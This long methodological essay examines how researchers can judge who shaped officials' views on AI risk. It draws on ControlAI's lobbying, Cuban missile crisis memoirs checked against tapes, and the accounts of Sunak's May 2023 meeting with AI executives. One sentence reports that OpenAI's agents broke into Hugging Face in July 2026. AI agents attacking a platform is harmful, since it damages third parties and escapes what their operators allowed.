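Researchers who study lobbying have faced this problem for decades. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three ways to measure influence: tracing the process, asking people who was influential, and checking how close the final policy came to what each group wanted. Dür finds problems with all three, but thinks researchers can make progress by combining them and collecting more data.

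Asking people who was influential measures reputation rather than influence. Lobbyists have reason to claim influence if they need donations and to deny it if they fear a backlash. Officials have the motives already described, and outside experts may be repeating what they read in the newspapers.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of its lobbying. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of the British parliamentarians she met agreed to support the group's public statement. Her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings and the statement had more than 100 supporters. In their evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary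 outreach* (2026), lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by 5 May and disclosed that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

The signatures are impressive for a new and alarming cause, especially since parliamentary staff had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But they don't show that the briefings persuaded all 125 signatories. The evaluation gives a success rate of about 48.5 percent for parliamentarians who had not supported the cause before they met ControlAI. Even if that rate held for all of the roughly 160 meetings, they would account for only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so people signed without a meeting or had made up their minds before it. Some may have heard about the campaign from colleagues or constituents, and others may have worried about AI for years.

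Signing the statement also does not require a full change of view. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a fact signatories can accept without sharing that opinion. They commit themselves to a view of the technology mainly by endorsing the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". That claim differs considerably from the strategic view of AGI, since it gives no reason to want to build such systems first.

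Small choices in reporting make the campaign look faster or larger than it was. García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and did so systematically from November. The evaluation counts from December and reports 125 signatures in sixteen months, or nearly eight a month. Counted from September, the signatures took about twenty months, or just over six a month. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff". According to the evaluation, 18 of those people were members.

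Such claims can also grow as other people repeat them. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers, turns García Martínez's British briefings into congressional ones.

The claims about results are harder to check. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, writes that the group's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and hearings in the Canadian Parliament. García Martínez is more careful and names two other causes of Parliament's growing interest, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress. She also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to say when a meeting has wasted their time, so she looks for signs that it was useful, such as an offer to introduce her to a colleague.

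Funders may claim more or less influence depending on who is asking. A foundation that wants to show its grants worked will stress what the recipients achieved. But when Politico asked about the fellows in Congress, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said the funder had not played "an active role in screening, training, or placement". The evaluation of ControlAI, by contrast, ends by recommending more funding for the group. Researchers should consider who each claim was meant to impress.

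### Critics who see a hidden hand

Critics of these groups also have reason to exaggerate their influence. Someone who dislikes a policy can discredit it by showing that a strange or self-interested group was behind it. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". In October 2023 The Citizens, a campaign group, published a report on the taskforce that Sunak had set up to study advanced AI. The report similarly attributed the Bletchley summit's focus on distant dangers to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy".

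The Citizens found real connections. Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included Demis Hassabis. David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received more than $2 million from funders with ties to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, another member, had run a team at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and the government named Christiano and Krueger to the taskforce in September. They may have shaped the agenda, but their appointments came too late to explain why Sunak wanted a summit, and he may have chosen them because he already shared their concerns. Christiano's career also shows why it is hard to separate the influence of companies from that of effective altruists. If he had persuaded a minister, his influence could have been attributed to either group.

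Similarly, Politico's article on the American fellows shows that their network had access to Congress, but much less about whether it persuaded anyone. Two fellows appear in photographs of a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would help draft legislation. Because Congress employs so few people who understand technology, even a handful of fellows could have made a difference. But a spokesperson for Senator Todd Young said his fellow mainly worked on biotechnology, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips.

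Dür's last method, checking who got what they wanted, gives mixed results. In 2023 critics feared that the network would push Congress into licensing AI developers. Altman also supported licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it. *Cheat sheet*, written in 2026, still counts "zero US federal safety requirements for AI development". If the network had taken over Washington, it would presumably have won some by then. But the controls on chip exports to China fitted what researchers at CSET had argued for, and Open Philanthropy had paid for most of CSET's work. Neither outcome shows what officials believed, because Congress fails to pass many laws that its members support, and the chip controls had justifications besides AGI.

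AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms from automated systems, makes a more careful criticism in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says that longtermism and effective altruism have powerful supporters and "receive outsized resources". Researchers can check the claim about resources against grant records without assuming that the money influenced anyone.

### Perhaps company chiefs did persuade them

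Officials may name company chiefs because those chiefs persuaded them, and the chiefs certainly had the opportunity. lgonza and the co-author used government disclosures to count at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. They wanted to show how badly the campaigners were outnumbered, and ControlAI mostly targets ordinary parliamentarians rather than ministers, but the gap is still very large.

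Some of these conversations were directly about AI. New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat. He also appeared before Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024, at the meeting that agreed the government's commitment to AI. If either prime minister named Hassabis as an influence, there would be little reason to suspect that the answer was meant to hide someone else's influence.

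Technical results also persuaded people such as Andrej Karpathy, who had no political reason to avoid naming an advocate. Events can have a similar effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The attack probably made him more worried, but it can't have first alarmed him, because he and Blumenthal had proposed licensing AI developers three years earlier.

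Officials sometimes credit outsiders. In September 2023 Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened. He had announced a few days earlier that he would not run for re-election, so he had less to lose than most senators. It is also more respectable to credit a RAND witness at a public hearing than to credit a campaigner who had asked for a meeting.

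García Martínez's advice to other campaigners shows how an official could accurately name a source for their views and still leave out the advocate. She advises against telling a parliamentarian that AI might cause extinction, because the parliamentarian will ask why anyone should believe her. She finds it works better to say that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said so, and then hand over the list of signatures. Parliamentarians look down the page and sometimes remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She also gives them short, memorable arguments so they can later explain their position in their own words.

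A parliamentarian who hears this pitch may truthfully say that the warnings of Hassabis and Altman convinced her. But the Center for AI Safety, whose funders include Open Philanthropy, organised the statement they signed, and García Martínez presented it to her. She might never have seen the warning without these campaigners, though she would probably have dismissed it if nobody famous had signed. A researcher who wants to know whose authority she trusted can accept her answer, but a funder deciding whether to support García Martínez needs to know what she would have heard without the pitch.

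Buchanan's account raises the same problem over a longer period. He wrote his "AI triad" paper for CSET, which opened in 2019 after a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The two technical results he credits came from OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. That grant probably made little difference to the results, because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI by the time they came out. The CSET grant is more likely to have mattered, because it paid for an institution where people who cared about AI and national security could work together, and several of them went from there into government. Buchanan can be right about what convinced him and still leave out much of why he and like-minded colleagues were in a position to act on it.

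Former officials' current jobs may also affect whom they mention. Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to Biden's AI policy, looked up 35 of his former staff who had worked on it and found that most had gone to universities and think tanks and some to the AI industry. People tend to be polite about their employers and funders, so some of these former officials could overstate the part that advocates played.

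Officials can probably report whose authority they trusted more accurately than how an argument reached them, so they probably understate the part played by advocates who work through staff, lists of famous names and friendly think tanks. Most of the time this looks more like ignorance than concealment, because Weiss's officials couldn't trace their ideas even when they had nothing to hide.

### Telling silence from ignorance

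Suppose Reyes says a chart of falling error rates convinced her, and doesn't mention an advocate. A campaigner says the chart was his and he gave it to her aide. The table shows what would help decide whether she is hiding his role, didn't know about it, or wasn't influenced by him.

| Explanation | Documents | Her answers | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is hiding his role | Notes or messages in which she discusses or thanks him | She names him in confidence but not on the record | Her aides remember her talking about him |
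| She doesn't know of it | His chart in the aide's draft, with his name gone by the time it reaches her | The same in both settings, though she may recognise the chart | The aide can say where it came from |
| He had no influence | Her view on record before the chart reached her office | The same in both settings | Similar officials whom he never reached came to the same view at the same time |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Reyes might thank the campaigner out of politeness, or name him in confidence because the interviewer seems to expect it. If her view was on record before the chart arrived, he didn't convert her, but he may have made her more certain or given her words to use in cabinet. Finding no written trace of him means little if her office did its business by phone. Her aide is the most useful witness, but has a reason to keep quiet if a foundation was paying the aide's salary.

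Researchers could use ControlAI's campaign to measure influence without relying on anyone's memory. The group knows when it briefed each parliamentarian, and the official record of debates shows what most of them said about AI before and after. A researcher could compare those briefed in early 2025 with those who eventually accepted a meeting but had not had one by the end of the year. New models and news stories would have reached both groups, so if only the first group began to talk about superintelligence soon after their briefings, the briefings probably made the difference. Those who agreed to meet first may already have been more interested in AI, so the researcher would also need to check that the two groups had talked about it equally often in 2024.

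## What happens when accounts are checked against documents?

Historians have spent more than sixty years checking people's accounts of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and came close to war. Several of the decision-makers later wrote memoirs, which historians can compare with President John F. Kennedy's secret tapes of many of his meetings and with American, Soviet and Cuban documents that have gradually come out since the 1980s. Rishi Sunak's meeting with three AI chief executives in May 2023 has left a much thinner public record, but it is enough to show that the accounts of the meeting can't all be right.

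### Robert Kennedy's memoir

Robert Kennedy was the president's brother, his attorney general and a member of ExComm, the group of advisers who met throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis. His memoir, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, a year after his assassination. Readers came away seeing him as a restrained man who had helped talk the group out of bombing Cuba. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces a heroic view of him, which had lasted nearly four decades, to the memoir.

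Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the Kennedy presidential library, also trusted the book until the early 1980s, when he became the first person from outside ExComm to hear the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he compares the book with the tapes claim by claim. Robert Kennedy wrote that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, frequently could not attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. Kennedy wrote that in the first five days the group spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else. He did raise the subject, but the group spent far less time on it than he claimed. He also wrote that he had supported a blockade, but on the tapes he kept pressing for an invasion after others had turned to the blockade. In the second week he suggested that bombing the missile bases might be better than confronting Soviet ships.

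Ordinary forgetting could explain why Kennedy's account wrongly leaves Rusk out of the room. But Stern also found that Rusk was the only member who openly challenged Kennedy's aggressive proposals, and most of the other errors make Kennedy look wiser or more peaceable than he sounded at the time.

Robert Kennedy also had a political motive. Stern thinks the Kennedys first meant the book to help the president's re-election in 1964. After the president's murder, Robert ran for the Senate instead. Kenneth O'Donnell, a White House aide, read a draft and remarked that he had thought Robert's brother was president during the crisis. Robert supposedly answered, "He's not running, and I am." This is the best-known anecdote about the memoir, but it is rather unreliable. Stern heard it in 2011 from another former White House staff member, and in a different version Robert replies that "Jack wouldn't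 mind".

A genuine quotation misled one of the historians who used it. Arthur Schlesinger, Robert Kennedy's biographer, found in Kennedy's private papers a remark from the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, warning that bombing the missile sites would "kill an awful lot of people". Schlesinger took it as proof that Kennedy had opposed military action from the start. On the tape, Kennedy argues that bombing would be too weak a response and that the United States should invade. Schlesinger wrote before the tapes were opened, so he could not have known the context of the remark.

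The tapes have not ended the argument about Kennedy. The historian Matthew Hayes accepts that Kennedy pushed for an invasion plan but thinks he saw his job as pressing the group to consider every alternative. Stern rejects this in a later article for History News Network, and in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, published there, he quotes Kennedy suggesting that the Americans stage an incident to justify an attack: "sink the Maine again or something!" (The *Maine* was an American battleship whose sinking helped to start a war with Spain in 1898.) That doesn't sound much like a man testing other people's arguments. But a recording can't show whether he meant what he said, nor could a recording of a minister telling her cabinet that AGI will decide the balance of power show whether she meant it.

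### The bargain over Turkey

On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy met alone with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of his own from Cuba. In *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no "quid pro quo", though the missiles in Turkey will probably be gone soon anyway.

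The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects and publishes declassified documents, has printed this passage beside the other participants' versions. In a cable to Moscow that same night, Dobrynin reported Kennedy as saying that the president was ready to reach an agreement on Turkey, would need four or five months to carry it out, and could say nothing about it in public. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described an informal assurance rather than a deal in a 1988 book, as did Rusk in his 1990 memoir.

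At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, understated the bargain. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's former speechwriter, replied with what he called a confession. Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal, but Sorensen had cut this when he edited the book because it was still a secret.

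Dobrynin's cable has its own slant. He and Kennedy both describe an argument about American flights over Cuba, and each wins it in his own account. In his memoir, Kennedy retorts that without the flights the Americans would still believe Khrushchev's promise not to put missiles there. In the cable, Dobrynin lectures the attorney general on the United Nations Charter, and Kennedy changes the subject. An ambassador reporting to Moscow wants to sound firm. But on Turkey the cable matches Sorensen's confession, and the Americans did remove their missiles from there the following spring.

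Khrushchev's memoirs, which he dictated in retirement, are wrong about one part of the conversation and right about another. He remembered Dobrynin reporting a fear that the American army might overthrow the president. In the cable, Robert Kennedy says only that some of the generals are "itching for a fight". But the volume published in 1974 correctly stated outright that President Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey in exchange, fifteen years before Sorensen admitted it.

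People can mislead in documents written at the time as easily as in memoirs, and often have better reasons to. A historian who checked *Thirteen Days* against American documents in the 1970s would probably have concluded that the book was accurate, because the Kennedys had kept the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis out of the files. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that Khrushchev confirmed the deal in a private letter to the president, which Robert Kennedy gave back so that no written record would exist. The president also misled former presidents about how the crisis had ended, according to the version of that article in The Nation. Bundy later wrote that he and the others who knew had "denied in every forum that there was any deal".

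### Putting the veterans in one room

Sorensen made his confession at one of a series of meetings that used critical oral history, a method that the psychologists James Blight and Janet Lang developed in the 1980s with the political scientist David Welch. They brought together people who had made the decisions, scholars who had studied them, and declassified documents from the governments involved. A former official would describe what he had thought at the time. A scholar could then show him a memo that contradicted his account, and someone from the other side could explain how the decision had looked to them. Welch told UNH Magazine that Blight's idea was to set up "constructive conflict between former decision-makers, documents and scholars".

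The first conference, in 1987, brought back ageing members of President Kennedy's circle, including Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense. Blight and Lang held five more on the missile crisis over the next 15 years, in Moscow, Havana and Antigua, and invited Soviet and Cuban veterans. The writer Frances FitzGerald, quoted in UNH Magazine, called the experience a "cross between oral history and group therapy". Blight and Lang have since organised more than two dozen such conferences on American foreign policy, according to the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada.

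Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, objected to critical oral history in *International Security* in 1990. According to *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (Reynolds, 2024), he welcomed the method's novelty but pointed out that participants misremember and try to shape how others interpret the past. This was a particular problem on the Soviet side, because Moscow's archives were closed and some of the most talkative witnesses were sons or aides of the men who had made the decisions. The historian Marc Trachtenberg complained the same year that nearly everything new and important about the Cuban missile crisis had come from American documents, though he was writing before the Moscow conference.

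Defenders of the method reply that documents leave out too much. Reynolds cites Rusk's remark that most of the thinking behind a decision never gets written down. The veterans' memories can also be checked, since the documents are at hand and the other veterans can object. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the literature, notes that people who testified at the conferences often brought supporting documents.

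The case of the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba supports both sides. At the Havana conference in January 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet operation, revealed that Soviet forces there had been armed with short-range nuclear weapons as well as the missiles the Americans had photographed. An American invasion could therefore have started a nuclear war on the beaches. Historians have since published documents about the weapons, and the National Security Archive has collected the most important. Gribkov was right that the weapons were there, and historians might not have known to look for the documents if he hadn't spoken.

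But Gribkov also said that the Soviet commander in Cuba had been free to use the nuclear weapons there against an invasion without asking Moscow. Kramer disputed this in an exchange in the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3 (Fall 1993)*. Documents that came out later include an order of 27 October 1962 forbidding the commander to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's permission. Gribkov's testimony was good evidence of what he had shipped to Cuba but much poorer evidence of who could have given the order to fire.

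Kramer was therefore right that historians should not accept such recollections unchecked, but it would have been a mistake to stop collecting them. Khrushchev and Sorensen gave better evidence about the bargain over Turkey than the American files did. Both had taken part in the events or in covering them up, and each disclosed something that a document could later confirm.

The conferences also benefited from having former adversaries in the room, which an AGI version would often lack. Sorensen spoke up because Dobrynin, who remembered the same conversation, was there and objected. If Sunak, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met to discuss May 2023, most of them would have little reason to correct one another, and Sunak now advises Amodei's company. Officials who opposed Sunak's plans at the time might be more useful participants.

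Showing people documents has another drawback, which Reynolds observed when he interviewed six retired Finnish decision-makers and an American diplomat about the 1990s. He let each of them tell the story before showing them papers from the archives. Some of these papers dealt with "Finlandization", the charge that Finland had bent its policies to please Moscow. Tarja Halonen, a former foreign minister and president, first said that nobody had talked about such things in her time, but after some hesitation she called it "a fear" among Finnish diplomats. The American, Joseph Presel, did not remember a remark that a Finnish document attributed to him. He doubted he had made it, but added, "if the Finns say I did, I'm sure I did."

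Halonen's second answer is useful because it gave Reynolds more information than the document did. Presel's agreement adds nothing because he was only deferring to the document, so counting him as a second source would mean counting the Finnish note-taker's account twice.

### Three accounts of one meeting

On 24 May 2023 Sunak, then prime minister, and his science secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. That day the government published a joint statement with the executives, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). It records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but it doesn't record who raised them or mention a summit.

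TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier version, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite conversation about AI and the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the AI Safety Summit Britain was planning for November, and got each to agree to let the government test new models before release.

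Sunak gave his own account in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a June 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Microsoft president Brad Smith. In this version, the executives came to Downing Street to warn him that the technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to start thinking about the risks. After thinking about it overnight, Sunak told his team, "We need to do something about this," and proposed a gathering of world leaders.

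| Account | When given | Who raised the risks | When the summit comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government | Same day | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| TIME, from two unnamed people | 20 months later | Sunak, to the executives' surprise | Sunak invites the executives at the meeting |
| Sunak on Tools and Weapons | Three years later | The executives, who had come to warn him | Sunak proposes it the next day |

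In all three accounts, Sunak and the heads of the three companies discuss serious risks from AI. The joint statement, the only one of the three to give the exact date, shows that these risks included existential threats. Sunak told Smith that he was planning the summit in "early '23" and had six months to do it. Six months before the November summit is May, so he remembered the length of time about right but was wrong to place it early in the year.

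### A declaration that nobody had published yet

The declaration in TIME's account is almost certainly the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed and which made that comparison. But the center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so Sunak could not have read it in the newspapers by the time he is supposed to have asked about it.

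The people who spoke to TIME may have merged two events. Sunak reposted the statement on Twitter the day after it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In the same post he said he had stressed the need for guardrails to AI companies the week before. The post connected the meeting with the statement, so someone who worked for him could easily have come to remember them as one occasion. John Dean made a similar mistake when he moved Nixon's remark about a million dollars to the wrong day. The magazine could also have merged the two events, since it describes the statement without quoting either source. If a source said only that Sunak had asked about "the extinction thing", the reporter would naturally have assumed that this meant the statement.

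Sunak may instead have seen a copy of the statement before its release. The center published it with hundreds of signatures already attached, so it must have been circulating for some time, and the three executives could have signed before they came to London. At least one politician, the American congressman Ted Lieu, signed it. That doesn't show that a copy had reached Downing Street by 24 May, but somebody who had been asked to sign could have passed it to one of Sunak's advisers. If so, TIME's account could be correct in every detail, and a researcher would want to know who had prepared Sunak to ask about extinction before the executives arrived.

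The last possibility is that Sunak asked about another document. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but none of the three executives had signed it. A better candidate is a blog post that Altman and two OpenAI colleagues published on 22 May, two days before the meeting. They raised the possibility of existential risk from superintelligence and compared it with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. Someone could later have confused this with a declaration about nuclear war and pandemics. But Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the post, so it would have been strange to ask all three why they had signed it.

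A merged memory seems the most likely explanation, because it requires only an ordinary mistake and Sunak had mentioned the two events together. An early copy is almost as likely. The Center for AI Safety could probably settle this by checking its email for when each executive signed and whether anyone in the British government had received the text.

Even if TIME's sources were wrong about the declaration, they could be right that Sunak raised the risks, just as Dean was right about Nixon despite getting many details wrong. But their claim about the declaration is the only part of their story that we can easily check against public records, and it doesn't match them, so we should be more cautious about the parts we can't check.

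### Who warned whom

Who brought up the risks affects where a researcher should look for the source of Sunak's view. If the executives raised them, they may have persuaded him that day, but if he did, he was already worried because of someone or something else.

Some evidence favours TIME's version. The government had announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI a month before the meeting, and a week before it Sunak had talked to reporters about the need for guardrails on his way to the G7 summit in Japan. In his Twitter post, the earliest account he gave of who said what, he also described himself as stressing guardrails to the companies. However, politicians usually describe themselves this way, and a taskforce partly meant to build up British AI doesn't show that he feared extinction.

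Other evidence favours Sunak's account. In a speech on 12 June 2023, he said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". This is close to what he told Smith three years later. But by the time of the speech, the pioneers had issued a public warning, which Sunak had reposted, so he may have had that in mind rather than a private conversation.

The executives can't have been very surprised that a politician wanted to talk about risk, since Altman had asked the US Senate on 16 May to regulate AI. Perhaps they were surprised that Sunak in particular did, after a pleasant discussion of economic growth, or perhaps TIME's source was an official who inferred their surprise from their faces. The executives could also have come intending to warn Sunak, who then raised the subject first. Both accounts would then be roughly true, and each side would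 remember having raised it.

Sunak's advisory roles give him a reason to prefer his version. He advises Anthropic and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, and he was speaking to Microsoft's president while attending a Microsoft event. His version makes the companies look responsible, because in it they go out of their way to warn a government about their own product. He shows less foresight in it than in TIME's version, which makes it slightly more credible, but more decisiveness. The podcast's introduction discloses both roles. An account he gave before he took them would be more useful.

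Sunak appears to have misremembered a minor detail. He told Smith that he thought, "from memory", that the only other time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had appeared together was at a congressional hearing. Altman testified at the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the academic Gary Marcus. Amodei testified in July, after the Downing Street meeting, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hassabis appeared at neither hearing. Sunak may have been thinking of the White House meeting on 4 May, which Altman and Amodei attended, but Google sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rather than Hassabis.

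### When Sunak decided on a summit

On 7 June 2023, as Sunak visited Washington, the government announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. He must have decided by then, and by his own account he did so on 25 May. That would have left 13 days to persuade his officials and sound out the Americans, which is fast but possible, especially since the government didn't name the venue, Bletchley Park, or the timing, early November, until late August.

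In TIME's account, Sunak invited the executives to the summit at the meeting itself, so he had already decided to hold it. The two versions differ by only a day or so, but if TIME is right, the meeting can't have caused the summit. TIME's mention of November probably comes from hindsight. Its sources may also have misdated an invitation that went out weeks later.

The joint statement doesn't mention a summit, but this is only weak support for Sunak's account. The statement also leaves out the promise of early access to models, which TIME says Sunak obtained at the same meeting and which he announced on 12 June. The closest it comes is saying that the executives agreed to work with the taskforce. Officials could have held back news of the summit for a later speech too. The statement does describe Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" on AI safety, which suggests that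 someone in government had ambitions of this kind before the meeting ended, but the phrase could as easily be routine government language.

Neither version shows that the meeting changed what Sunak believed about AGI, and none of the three accounts uses the term. In the joint statement, AI is "the defining technology of our time", and on the podcast it is one of the forces that will shape politics and economics for years. Both descriptions express the weaker form of the strategic view, in which AI is a top concern of state. Sunak told Smith that he had thought about AI before meeting the executives, having worked in California, so he may already have held that view and learned only about the risks from them.

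The briefing that officials wrote for Sunak before the meeting would probably settle most of this. If it contained questions about extinction or a line about a summit, TIME's version would look much stronger. A private secretary's note of the discussion should show who raised what. Sunak remembers that some officials were nervous about his idea, so if he first proposed a summit on 25 May, their worried emails should start around then and not before. The companies may have kept their own briefings, which would show whether the executives had planned to deliver a warning. Some of the government's papers may stay closed for years. None of the three accounts quotes Chloe Smith, who was in the meeting.

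### What each kind of document leaves out

A readout, the official summary of a meeting, is often the only document available at first. It usually establishes who met, when, and which subjects both sides were willing to mention. Officials write it to make their own side look purposeful and to avoid embarrassing the guests. In the statement of 24 May, the verbs used for Sunak are "made clear", "set out" and "outlined", while the executives mostly "agreed". That pattern would probably be the same whoever did most of the talking. Awkward content, such as a mention of existential threats, is better evidence than flattering content, because someone had to decide to include it despite the awkwardness.

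Meeting logs are more regular. British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, briefly stating the purpose of each. Such a list could show whether Hassabis had briefed Sunak alone before 24 May, in which case Sunak might have combined the two conversations. But the lists mostly leave out aides, phone calls and occasions a minister considers private. Companies and large charities ask for formal meetings, so they will appear in the logs more often than a friend who sends a minister an essay. The March 2023 dinner mattered most for Anna Reyes, the invented official, but the log might omit it if she went as a private guest.

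People usually write emails and messages with less thought of the public. The OpenAI founders' emails, for example, showed that Altman had proposed the lab weeks before the quarrel that Musk says caused it. But people who write emails still want something from the recipient. An executive who writes to an investor will sound more certain about AGI than he is, and an adviser who wants a minister's attention will make a conversation sound more alarming than it was. Emails also tend to begin after people have already talked, so the first email about an idea may come well after the idea. People who expect a court or a journalist to read their messages will call instead.

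Private notes and diaries come closest to recording what someone thought, but they reach researchers through families, editors and lawyers. Robert Kennedy's published book left out the bargain over Turkey that his diary recorded, so a researcher should ask for the original. Loose notes can also be hard to date. The Kennedy library released a handwritten note in which Robert told the president, "if we go in we go in hard". It was in a file for 16 October 1962, but Stern argues that Robert wrote it on the night of the 27th, because it refers to a meeting at nine in the evening and to reserve forces that the president had only just called up. If so, Robert wrote it after his talk with Dobrynin and was still thinking about an attack on the night he offered the bargain.

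Drafts show what people added and removed. Successive versions of the joint statement might show whether Downing Street or the companies added the words "existential threats", and whether an earlier version mentioned a summit. But drafts seldom show why something changed. Sorensen cut the missiles from Kennedy's book to keep a secret, but a historian comparing the diary with the typescript could as easily have concluded that Kennedy had changed his mind. A draft may also contain an argument that only its author believed, as when a speechwriter puts AGI into a speech and the minister crosses it out.

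A person's earlier articles and speeches are the easiest documents to find, and they are good evidence that a belief is at least as old as the person claims, as Ben Buchanan's 2020 article on computing power is for him. Earlier writing is much weaker evidence that a belief was absent. Officials write about what their job and their readers require, and until about 2023 a serious person could lose some credibility by talking about AGI in public. If Reyes published nothing about AGI before her dinner, she may not have believed in it yet, or she may have believed in it for years and thought it wiser not to say so.

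## Who should be interviewed, and what should they be asked?

Chloe Smith, whoever took the notes and the staff who briefed each side might be able to say who raised the dangers of AI at Rishi Sunak's meeting in May 2023, which can't be established from the public record. A few interviews with these people would reveal more about the meeting than dozens with ministers and executives who had nothing to do with it.

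### Choosing people for what they know

In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024) advise researchers to choose people for their relevance rather than interview as many as they can. Many academics treat a large number of interviews as a sign of quality. The journal *Gender & Society*, for example, warns that it closely scrutinizes papers based only on interviews with fewer than 35 people. A study of a whole profession's views may need that many. But only a few people could have watched Anna Reyes, the invented official, come to believe that AGI would decide the balance of power, and interviewing thirty others wouldn't make up for missing one of them.

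The political scientist Oisín Tansey made a similar case in 2007, in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*. A random sample could by chance leave out the aide who wrote the crucial memo. Tansey preferred purposive sampling, in which researchers pick people based on the posts they held and on who others say mattered.

Job titles can mislead interviewers about who took part in a decision, though. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, learned about the missiles in Cuba only after the Americans had found them, as Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo point out. He could describe his talk with Robert Kennedy at first hand, but not Khrushchev's decision to put the missiles there. A technology minister who gave all the speeches about AGI may likewise have had no part in the decisions about it.

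Purposive sampling suits questions about one person or one decision. It can't show how often chief executives persuade officials, because the researcher has picked people who were close to a suspected case of persuasion. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher could list everyone who served as a deputy national security adviser in a group of countries between 2022 and 2026, approach all of them, and report how many refused.

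Researchers also need to talk to people who lost the argument. *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies* (Widner 2022) draws on a decade of interviews with government reformers for a Princeton University programme. The programme's standard list of interviewees includes likely critics, counterparts from another party and "the vanquished". For the American chip controls, these would be officials who argued against the policy, since they have little reason to repeat the story that Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan tell.

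Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo suggest stopping when another interview with the same kind of person would add little. A researcher can sometimes stop sooner if an interviewee says something they would be unlikely to say unless it were true. For example, a right-wing deputy interviewed for a study of a Chilean tax reform said the opposition had reluctantly accepted the reform because blocking it would have hurt the opposition's presidential candidates, a motive few politicians would invent for themselves.

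In AI policy, where many people know one another, repeated answers are a less reliable sign that a researcher has done enough interviews. Solarino and Aguinis (2020), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, asked 37 management researchers how they had interviewed business leaders. Seventy-six percent relied on referrals or whoever was available when they couldn't reach the people they wanted. Three friends from the Biden White House might give matching accounts, leading the researcher to stop too early. Solarino and Aguinis recommend looking for someone likely to disagree once the answers start to repeat.

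### Both ends of the link

If a newspaper reports that an executive persuaded Reyes over dinner, a researcher who interviews only one of them has to rely on that person's account of the other's side. The executive knows what he said and what he hoped to achieve, and Reyes may not know that he had planned the conversation for weeks. But he can't see whether she believed him, and she can say what she took from it.

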